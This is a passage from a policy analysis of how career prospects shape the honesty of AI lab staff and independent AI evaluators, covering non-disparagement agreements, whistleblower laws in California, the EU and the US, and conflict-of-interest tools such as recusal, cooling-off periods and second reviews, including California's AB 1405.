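The agreements influenced staff mainly through shares they had already earned, so they are poor evidence about the effect of future jobs. But a lifelong promise not to criticise a leading developer could also limit where a person worked next. A former employee who signed would have risked a breach by publishing evaluations of OpenAI's models or advising a government on how to regulate them. She would have been freer to join another developer, where her job wouldn't require her to say anything about OpenAI in public.

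Kokotajlo kept his shares and later founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. Speaking out didn't end his career in the field, but he continued it outside the large developers, so his case doesn't show whether one of them would have hired him.

### Anonymous and open signatures

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

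Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names. Four of them still worked at OpenAI and could have lost their jobs. The other two had already left the company. They may have feared that signing would hurt their chances of getting another job, but they may also have owned OpenAI shares and worried that the company would stop them from selling in future. Five other former OpenAI employees signed by name, while no current employee did, which suggests that leaving made people more willing to be identified.

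One signatory who still worked at Google DeepMind gave his name. He may have trusted his employer more, but he also had less to fear because the letter mainly criticized OpenAI.

More recently, some staff have criticised their own employer openly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with a colleague who resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI, and said that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger is a senior researcher with a strong reputation, so rivals would probably want to hire him whatever he had said, but a junior engineer can't assume that she would be treated the same way.

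His reply was also a general judgement about the field. An employee takes much less risk by saying that nobody knows how to control very capable AI than by revealing that her own company ignored a particular test result. A prospective employer may share the general view, as many senior people in AI do. If she revealed the test result, that employer would see that she might one day expose its secrets too.

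A long list of names on an open letter is weak evidence that staff no longer fear for their careers, because those who are most afraid don't sign, and the list doesn't show how many of them there are. Signing with many others is also safer than reporting a hazard alone. A developer that refused to hire any of 1,000 signatories would rule out much of the field, but it could easily avoid hiring 13.

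A letter's organisers could learn more by letting staff sign either openly or anonymously, with someone independent verifying each signatory's employer. If staff looking for a new job chose anonymity more often than colleagues of similar rank who planned to stay, that would point to fear about future jobs. The organisers would have to ask about job plans in confidence, and they would still miss everyone who didn't sign.

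### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Hubinger supported a colleague, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining, the main stage of training a large model, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Coxon said this meant he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so his warning seems unlikely to have been an attempt to help OpenAI.

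How much he gave up isn't public. If his shares were due to vest evenly over four years, staying two more months would have given him an eighth of them, and he would have lost the rest if he resigned then. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested.

He may also have given up future jobs, because few companies do pretraining research on the largest models and he had publicly accused two of them of gambling with people's lives. But fear of career damage keeps people quiet only while they still want the career. He also called for more coordination between developers and possibly a pause in making models more capable, so he may no longer have wanted to do that work. If so, losing the chance of another such job would have mattered little to him.

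Coxon's resignation also differed from a report of hidden wrongdoing. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what competitive pressure would lead to. His case shows that a researcher may give up a lot of money to give a general warning, but it doesn't show whether he would have disclosed a specific fault while still employed.

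A dismissal at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to identify retaliation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

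Outsiders can't tell which account is true. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages other staff from speaking. It could also affect her next job, because a recruiter who reads about the case sees both an accusation of misconduct and a history of opposing a launch, and could reject her for either reason without saying which.

### Surveys about speaking up

There appears to be no published survey, with a known response rate, of whether staff at the leading AI companies would report a risk or whether they fear for their next job. A 2011 survey of American workers, cited by CFA Institute, gives some idea of how common fear is among other workers. It found that 45% had seen wrongdoing and that 65% of those had reported it. Among those who had not, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason, so about 16% of workers who saw wrongdoing stayed silent at least partly out of fear.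 Retaliation usually means action by the current employer, so the survey doesn't show how many were thinking about future jobs.

Moral concerns may influence disclosure more than fear does. They predicted whistleblowing better than fear of reprisal did when Dungan, Young and Waytz analysed answers from more than 42,000 US government employees, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*. But government employees have more legal protection than most private staff and can often spend a whole career with one employer, so they may have less to fear.

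A useful survey of AI staff would ask about specific actions, because someone who would tell her manager about a fault might never tell a regulator. It would also ask staff how they expected each action to affect their current job, their shares and their chances of being hired elsewhere. A low response rate would be a serious problem, because the people most afraid of being identified are the least likely to answer.

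### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some AI staff from retaliation. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it is still pending, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

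| Law | People covered | Concerns covered |
|---|---|---|
| California | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act |
| EU | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |
| US federal bill | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond properly to a specific danger |

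California's law covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to the press. It leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety, or a third-party evaluator, who isn't the developer's employee. The law also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to the person who used it.

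The state's protections could change. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill could have a committee hearing in November.

These laws mainly protect an employee's current job. If a company dismisses a protected employee for making a report, she can sue, and a court can examine emails, performance reviews and the timing of the decision. In California, once she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

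A rival's decision not to hire her is much harder to challenge. She may never know that the company considered her, and it can always say that another candidate was better. California makes it illegal for a former employer to block someone's next job by misrepresenting her, but a truthful remark that she "clashed with the leadership" could do as much damage. The EU directive goes further by prohibiting bad references and industry blacklists as forms of retaliation. However, the blacklist has to come from a formal or informal agreement, so the ban doesn't cover companies that each decide independently that she is too much trouble.

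Experience with an earlier law suggests that protecting employees' current jobs may not be enough to encourage disclosure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who reported financial wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 18% of frauds before the Act and 13% afterwards, again excluding those that management revealed. They suggest that job protection means little to someone whose colleagues shun her and who may never be promoted again.

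The fall in the employees' share is partly due to auditors, who began to expose many more frauds after the Act and so reduced everyone else's share. Without the auditors' cases, the employees' share was about 20% before the Act and 17% after it. The data show no sign that the protection helped, but the later period included only five cases from employees, which is too few to show that it failed.

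An employer's protections against retaliation may encourage internal reporting more than external reporting. An internal report is less likely to reach other employers, so a promise from the current one removes more of the risk. Researchers at North Carolina State University and Bucknell University found that strong policies against retaliation could encourage employees to report problems within the company, while money didn't necessarily do so, according to NC State's *Protections, Not Money, Can Boost Internal Corporate Whistleblowing* (2015).

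Money does seem to affect whether employees report to the authorities. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often offers them a reward, but only 14% in other industries. Dey and colleagues found that court rulings that made these rewards more generous led to 6.9% more lawsuits, and they found no sign that the extra suits were mostly baseless.

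A reward can compensate a whistleblower for losing future jobs that no law can protect. Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000, enough to cover the estimated loss of $6,500 a year for more than two decades. Rewards would be harder to use this way in AI. California's AI law provides no reward and limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Even if the state copied the False Claims Act and gave a whistleblower up to 30% of the penalty, she would receive at most $300,000 per violation, a fifth of what OpenAI's average employee received in stock in 2025.

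Anonymity protects future jobs more directly, because a rival company can't reject someone for a report it doesn't know she made. Anonymity works best when many people could have made the report. A company could help by letting more staff see safety test results, though this would also give more people the chance to leak them or take them to a competitor.

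## Rules for managing conflicts over future employment

Most rules on future employment take effect only when someone starts talking to an employer or changes jobs, so they don't cover an evaluator who hopes for a job but has told nobody. Checks on her work can catch a slanted report even then, so they are probably more important. The most specific law for private AI auditors so far seems to be California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026. From 2029, it will bar auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. Lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to make them wait 12 months after the audit.

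### Disclosure and recusal

18 U.S.C. 208, the US law that Druyun broke, makes it a crime for an official to take part in a matter that affects the finances of a company with which she is negotiating for a job. The law leaves the job just as attractive but bars her from the decisions she could use to earn it.

The law, as given in NIH's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), covers staff of the executive branch, independent agencies and Federal Reserve banks, as well as temporary government advisers. It should therefore apply to staff at CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, but not at METR, a private non-profit. According to the Office of Government Ethics' guide to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, the law applies only if the official takes part in a matter personally and substantially, and there is a close causal link between the matter and the company's finances.

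One exception allows the official to take part if she fully discloses the conflict and the person who appointed her approves in writing beforehand, according to PolicyRisk's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. A wilful breach can bring up to five years in prison, but prosecutions seem to be rare. TRAC, a research group that collects federal enforcement records, listed two for the 2026 fiscal year in its own *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*.

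Federal ethics rules also require officials to recuse themselves when they are seeking a job, even if they have not begun to negotiate (CustomsMobile's *§ 2635.601*). An official who gets an unexpected message from a recruiter counts as seeking work if she gives any answer other than a refusal. This standard is useful for AI evaluators because it sets a clear date when the conflict begins.

Recusal's main weakness is that it relies on people to report themselves. An evaluator who tells her manager about job talks reveals that she may leave and could lose an interesting assignment, so she has a reason to wait until the offer is firm. By then she may have written most of the report. Recusal also does not cover work she did while she was only hoping an employer would approach her.

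Private company auditors have a similar duty to disclose. Before accepting a client, and every year afterwards, audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that could reasonably bear on their independence, as Charnock and colleagues note. An AI evaluation body could ask each evaluator on the same timetable about job applications, conversations with recruiters and companies they would like to join. Some evaluators would hide their hopes, but a direct question would make it harder for them to tell themselves that the subject never came up.

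### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes a future job less valuable by delaying it. In the best-known American example, Congress required one for bank examiners in 2004, and four agencies implemented it through the rules in the Federal Register's *One Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005). For one year after leaving her agency, a senior examiner may not accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant of a bank she examined. The ban also covers any company that controls the bank, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *One-year post-employment restrictions* (2012).

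The rule covers few people. The Federal Reserve's version, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, applies only to someone who was the bank's senior examiner for at least two of her last 12 months at the Federal Reserve. That work must also have been a substantial part of her duties and brought her into routine contact with the bank's staff. An agency's head can waive the ban for an individual. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the chair must certify in writing that the waiver won't harm the integrity of the agency's supervision, according to Chan Robles' *One-year post-employment restriction*. An examiner who breaks the rule can lose her new job and be fined.

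This ban is stricter than the one federal staff avoided by keeping their salaries down, because it forbids the job itself instead of only certain contacts with the former agency. But it is easy to avoid. An examiner who switches to examining another bank 11 months before she resigns can join the first bank immediately. A deputy who did much of the examining may not count as a senior examiner. The rule also doesn't stop a senior examiner from joining a competing bank the day after she leaves.

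The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's cooling-off rule for company auditors (15 U.S.C. 78j-1(l)) restricts the audit firm instead of the person. A client that gives a member of its audit team a top executive or finance post too soon has to find another audit firm, so it has a reason to delay the appointment. Team members can still take less senior posts at the client immediately.

A similar rule could backfire in AI. Suppose a developer dislikes a strict evaluation body and only three others can test its models. The developer could disqualify the whole strict body for a year by hiring one of its evaluators into a senior post. Applying the rule only to the individual evaluator would avoid this, as would making the developer pay for a replacement chosen by someone else.

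### Checks on the evaluator's work

Look-back reviews raise the chance that someone will discover a favour to a future employer after the employee has taken the job. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires these reviews at American credit-rating agencies. When an analyst goes to work for a company whose debt she rated, or for a bank that issued or sold securities she rated, the agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced ratings she worked on during the previous year. If so, it must revise them where appropriate. Agencies must also report certain job moves to the SEC, which makes the reports public.

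A rating agency reviewing its own work wants accurate ratings, but finding bias would embarrass it and might anger a client. An AI evaluation body would face the same conflict, so someone outside it should choose at least some of the reviewers.

Look-back reviews would also have to be much quicker in AI. A bond may last for 10 years, so correcting its rating can still help investors. Leading AI developers release a new model about every two months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. If an evaluator joined a developer a year after testing its model, the review might concern a model six releases old. It could still show whether she had been lenient and whether her more recent reports should be rechecked.

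The reviewer would also need evidence. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documents that support their audit results for at least 10 years, so the reviewer could check whether an auditor's records justified her conclusion. But the records won't reveal a test she never ran. To repeat an embedded evaluation, the reviewer would need access to the developer's systems again, so the original contract should guarantee that access.

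Staff rotation limits how long an evaluator and a company can do each other favours. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the lead partner on a listed American company's audit to change after five years. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating AI evaluators between successive reviews, mainly to prevent them from becoming too familiar with the developer. Rotation might also weaken the incentive that future jobs create, because a developer gains less from rewarding an evaluator who won't return. But each new evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems work, and she may want a job there just as much as her predecessor did.

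A second review is more promising because it takes place whether or not the evaluator changes jobs. In the earlier worked example, an evaluator could gain $60,000 by playing down a flaw, against a 10% chance of losing $500,000. Suppose another evaluator retests one report in five and would find the flaw 60% of the time, which gives a 12% chance of discovery. If this is independent of the original 10%, the overall chance rises to about 21% and the expected loss to $104,000, which is more than the gain. If the new job were worth $1.5 million a year more than her present one, the expected gain would be $300,000, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 60% for the expected loss to outweigh it.

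A second evaluator can also correct a biased report even if the first evaluator sincerely believed it and so did not fear a penalty. This calculation leaves out that advantage.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that an oversight body check randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that have drawn credible complaints. The oversight body could accept the work, require corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluation body with serious or repeated failures could not take new assignments while the oversight body reconsidered its status. The paper also suggests hiding test cases among an evaluator's ordinary work, so that she doesn't know when someone is checking her.

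But a second evaluator may have the same prospective employers as the first. The paper cites research describing "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and staff at the leading developers. If both evaluators hope to join the same company, their agreement is less reassuring. An evaluation body could use a reviewer from a university or another industry, but that person might miss a subtle technical flaw. For important findings, it may need two reviewers, one who knows the systems and one with no prospect of working for the developer.

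### Better pay for public evaluators

Raising an evaluator's pay narrows the gap between her current salary and what she would earn in the job she hopes for. It needs no enforcement, and it works even if she tells no one her plans. Congress already allows bank regulators and the SEC to pay more than most federal agencies.

But public bodies can't match the highest offers. In the worked example, a raise of just over $50,000 a year would remove the evaluator's financial incentive to be lenient. If the developer paid $1.5 million a year more than she earned, the raise would have to exceed $1.25 million a year. Better pay could still matter for junior evaluators, whose outside offers are smaller, and it could help a public body recruit people who would otherwise never apply.

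*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a compulsory fund for evaluations. AI companies would pay into it, but a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. The fund could pay for higher salaries without making evaluators depend on the companies they test. The paper also suggests that the body overseeing evaluators might be better off outside government, partly to avoid limits on public salaries.

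Part of an evaluator's pay could depend on later checks of her work. She might receive a bonus two years after a review if a second team had found it sound, even if she had left by then. The bonus should reward accuracy, because paying her by the number of faults she reported would encourage her to exaggerate.

### How California's rule changed

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The version lawmakers considered in July 2025 included a 12-month cooling-off period, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described as a way to prevent "possible collusion". The signed text, published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), takes a different approach.

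| | July 2025 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the audited company | No job within 12 months after the audit | No seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job while taking part in the audit |
| Coming from the audited company | No audit by anyone it employed in the previous 12 months | No assignment for 12 months, but only if the person's job there substantially involved the subject of the audit |
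| Other conflicts | No financial interest beyond the audit fee | No interest or relationship reasonably expected to impair independence |
| Start date | 2027 | 2029 |

The signed law is stricter about job talks than the 2025 version, which, read literally, let an auditor negotiate with the company throughout the audit as long as she waited a year before accepting the job. The signed law forbids the kind of conversation that Druyun had with Boeing. It also explicitly covers any individual conducting the audit. The earlier ban applied to the "enrolled AI auditor", which could be a firm, so it was less clear whether it covered each member of staff.

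However, the signed law does much less to reduce the reward for leniency. An auditor who finishes on a Friday can start work at the company the following week. In the worked example, a one-year bar was enough to make honesty more profitable than leniency. But the signed law would not change the evaluator's expected gain from leniency, because it only delays job discussions until the audit ends, and an auditor who already expects an offer doesn't need to discuss it sooner.

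She could also leave the audit team early. The ban applies "while participating in the audit", so she appears free to negotiate with the company after she leaves, even if her colleagues later rely on her tests. The ban also does not mention jobs with the company's rivals.

The objections quoted in the committee's 2025 analysis don't explain why lawmakers dropped the 12-month ban. The Business Software Alliance argued that AI auditing was too immature for compulsory audits of private companies, and other industry groups objected to the bill's whistleblower protections.

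California's Government Operations Agency could still restore a cooling-off period, because registered auditors must follow any further standards of independence that it adopts. The public will be able to report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. After giving an auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. If the registered auditor is a firm, the penalty may have little effect on a former employee who has already moved to the developer.

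Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. The law also covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary evaluation, such as METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, probably wouldn't be covered.

### Other AI laws and proposals

Several other laws and bills require AI evaluators to be independent, but independence can mean different things. California's SB 813, which became law alongside AB 1405, lets evaluation bodies apply for official recognition if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use them. Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the largest developers, whose annual audits begin in 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require an assessment every six months by a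 body licensed through the Department of Commerce.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* summarises all three and mentions no rule on evaluators' later jobs in any of them. The summaries are brief and may have left out such a rule. The words "financially independent" don't show that one exists, because an evaluator who owns no shares in a developer and receives no money from it may still hope to work there.

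The frequency of assessments affects how well a ban on job negotiations would work. If there were two assessments a year, each lasting two months, a ban that applied only during assessments would leave evaluators free to negotiate for the other eight months, including just before the next assessment began. If the evaluation were continuous and embedded, the same ban would prevent evaluators from negotiating for as long as they stayed on the team.

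A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluation bodies from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would make it harder for a developer to sue a strict evaluator, but it would also reduce the legal risk of writing a careless report that happened to please the developer. Second reviews would therefore matter more.

The EU's AI Act requires members of an expert panel that advises regulators to be independent of AI providers and to publish declarations of interests. These declarations would reveal a hoped-for job only if the form asked about prospective employers, and a panel member might be reluctant to name one in public. Charnock and colleagues note that developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models.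 In the UK, staff at the AI Security Institute are civil servants, who may need permission to take certain outside jobs for up to two years after they leave.

Evaluators have also begun to set their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation bodies, has published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Payment can't depend on the result, and evaluators have to disclose potential conflicts such as financial dependence, according to Brundage and colleagues. People who directly own shares in the company being evaluated, or whose close relatives do, should recuse themselves.

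Charnock and colleagues, drawing on the forum's conditions for embedded evaluations, say that evaluators should avoid payments "or other rewards" that depend on their findings. This rule would clearly exclude a job promised in return for a favourable report, but probably not one the evaluator merely hoped for, because nobody had made that job depend on the findings.

The research proposals go further than these rules, but they differ on which jobs to restrict.

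| Proposal | Later job with the assessed company | Later job with its rival | Evaluators who recently worked for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Cooling-off period | No specific restriction | Cooling-off period, with a limited role as subcontractors if it would exclude too many people |
| Charnock and colleagues | Optional cooling-off period | Optional cooling-off period | Disclosure and case-by-case management instead of a blanket ban |

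Neither proposal recommends a length for the cooling-off period. Charnock and colleagues want the period to cover jobs at rival developers, partly to protect trade secrets. They argue that an embedded evaluator under a strong restriction might be less likely to leak secrets than the developer's own employees, who may be able to join a competitor immediately. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* puts more weight on recusal, outside control of assignments, and quality checks.

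Charnock and colleagues suggest putting cooling-off periods in contracts, but California courts might treat them like non-compete clauses and refuse to enforce them. A ban in state law would avoid this problem, so the loss of AB 1405's 12-month rule may matter more than it first appears. A developer could also announce that it won't hire anyone who assessed it in the past year, but it could abandon that policy to hire someone it wanted.

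Where the law doesn't apply, an evaluator's obligations come mainly from her employer's conflict policy and the employer's contract with the developer. A policy that requires disclosure only of shares and past jobs doesn't cover the conflict that begins when a recruiter contacts her. A better policy would specify whom she must tell, how quickly, and what will happen to her assignment.

### An approach from a rival

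Suppose an embedded evaluator is six weeks into a 12-week review of how a developer monitors its AI agents. A recruiter from the developer's main rival offers to discuss a job running the rival's monitoring team, which pays three times her salary. She is interested but hasn't replied.

| Rule or proposal | Would it cover the rival's approach? |
|---|---|
| Section 208, if she worked for the US government | Only if they began to negotiate and her review directly affected the rival's finances |
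| Cooling-off rule for bank examiners | No, because it covers only the examined bank and companies that control it |
| AB 1405 | Not by name, though its general test of independence might apply |
| Brundage and colleagues | Disclosure would probably cover it, but the cooling-off period would not |
| Charnock and colleagues | Yes, through both disclosure and a cooling-off period |

An evaluator who expects to join a developer's rival has little reason to be lenient toward that developer. She might instead exaggerate its faults to help her future employer, or search harder for faults to prove her skill. She might also leave a clever monitoring technique out of her notes so that she can take it with her. A rule that covers only leniency would not address exaggerated findings or withheld techniques.

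Under a sensible policy, an evaluator approached about a job would tell her manager the same day. If she refused the offer, the manager would record the approach and let her continue, because removing her would allow a rival to disrupt the review by sending a single message. If she wanted to pursue the job, the evaluation body would save a copy of her notes and draft findings before the talks began. A colleague would then finish the tests and write the conclusions. She would explain what she had learned about the system but receive no new confidential material.

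The saved draft would allow a comparison like the one investigators made with the offshore inspector's reports. If she had described a weakness as minor in week five and wanted to call it severe in week seven, her colleague could ask what new evidence justified the change. The draft wouldn't reveal bias that began before the recruiter called, when she may already have been hoping to hear from the rival.

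The developer has good reason to want to know about the evaluator's job talks, because she has seen its confidential systems. But it could also use them as an excuse to remove an evaluator who had found embarrassing faults. The evaluation body should therefore tell the developer about the conflict and let it restrict access to secrets unrelated to the review, but still decide who finishes the review. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* takes a similar approach to assignments, under which companies could challenge an evaluation body over a documented conflict but couldn't choose its replacement.

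This plan needs a colleague who can take over. If a rival had approached METR's only tester halfway through the three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, METR might have had to choose between an evaluator with a conflict and a newcomer with 10 days to learn the system. A second evaluator who followed the work from the start, even for one day a week, would make that choice easier.

If she took the job, a cooling-off period of several months would make her knowledge of the developer's systems less useful to the rival. The evaluation body should also re-examine her reports on both companies, since she may have been harsh on the developer and, in an earlier review, lenient on the rival.

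### The small pool of experts

The strongest objection to strict rules is that they would leave too few people able to do the work. How strong this objection is depends on whether a rule restricts people who come from AI companies or people who go to them.

Rules restricting people who come from AI companies immediately reduce the supply of evaluators. Suppose there are 60 qualified evaluators, of whom 24 worked at one of four leading developers in the past year, six at each. Barring all 24 from every evaluation would remove 40% of the pool, leaving 36 people. Barring them only from evaluating their former employer would leave 54 for each review. If only two of the six had worked on the subject of the review, a rule like the one in AB 1405 would leave 58.

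Brundage and colleagues' subcontractor route would also let some of the remaining people help, for example by running a test that someone else designed. Brundage and colleagues accept that a lead auditor might act as a "front" while the subcontractor did all the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, citing evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results. They also want any departure from the usual conflict rules to be justified and prominently disclosed.

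Rules that restrict evaluators from later working at AI companies don't remove anyone who is already evaluating models, but they may lead fewer people to apply. This seems to have happened when American states restricted the jobs that legislators could take after leaving office. An evaluation body could reduce this effect by barring evaluators only from companies they had recently assessed, and by paying them until the restriction ended.

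Suppose an evaluation body employs 20 evaluators at $200,000 each, and two leave every year for developers they have assessed. Paying both their full salaries during a six-month cooling-off period would cost $200,000, or 5% of the body's $4 million salary bill. The money should come from the evaluation body or an independent fund, because a payment from the developer would put the evaluator on its payroll before the cooling-off period ended. Salary alone wouldn't make up for the shares an evaluator might have earned at the developer, so the rule could still deter the strongest candidates from joining the evaluation body.

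A small pool of qualified staff is a reason to limit bans, but not to skip disclosure or second reviews. Disclosure by itself excludes nobody. Second reviews take up scarce time, but an evaluation body can concentrate them on ambiguous findings about a prospective employer, where a small change of wording could affect whether a model is released.
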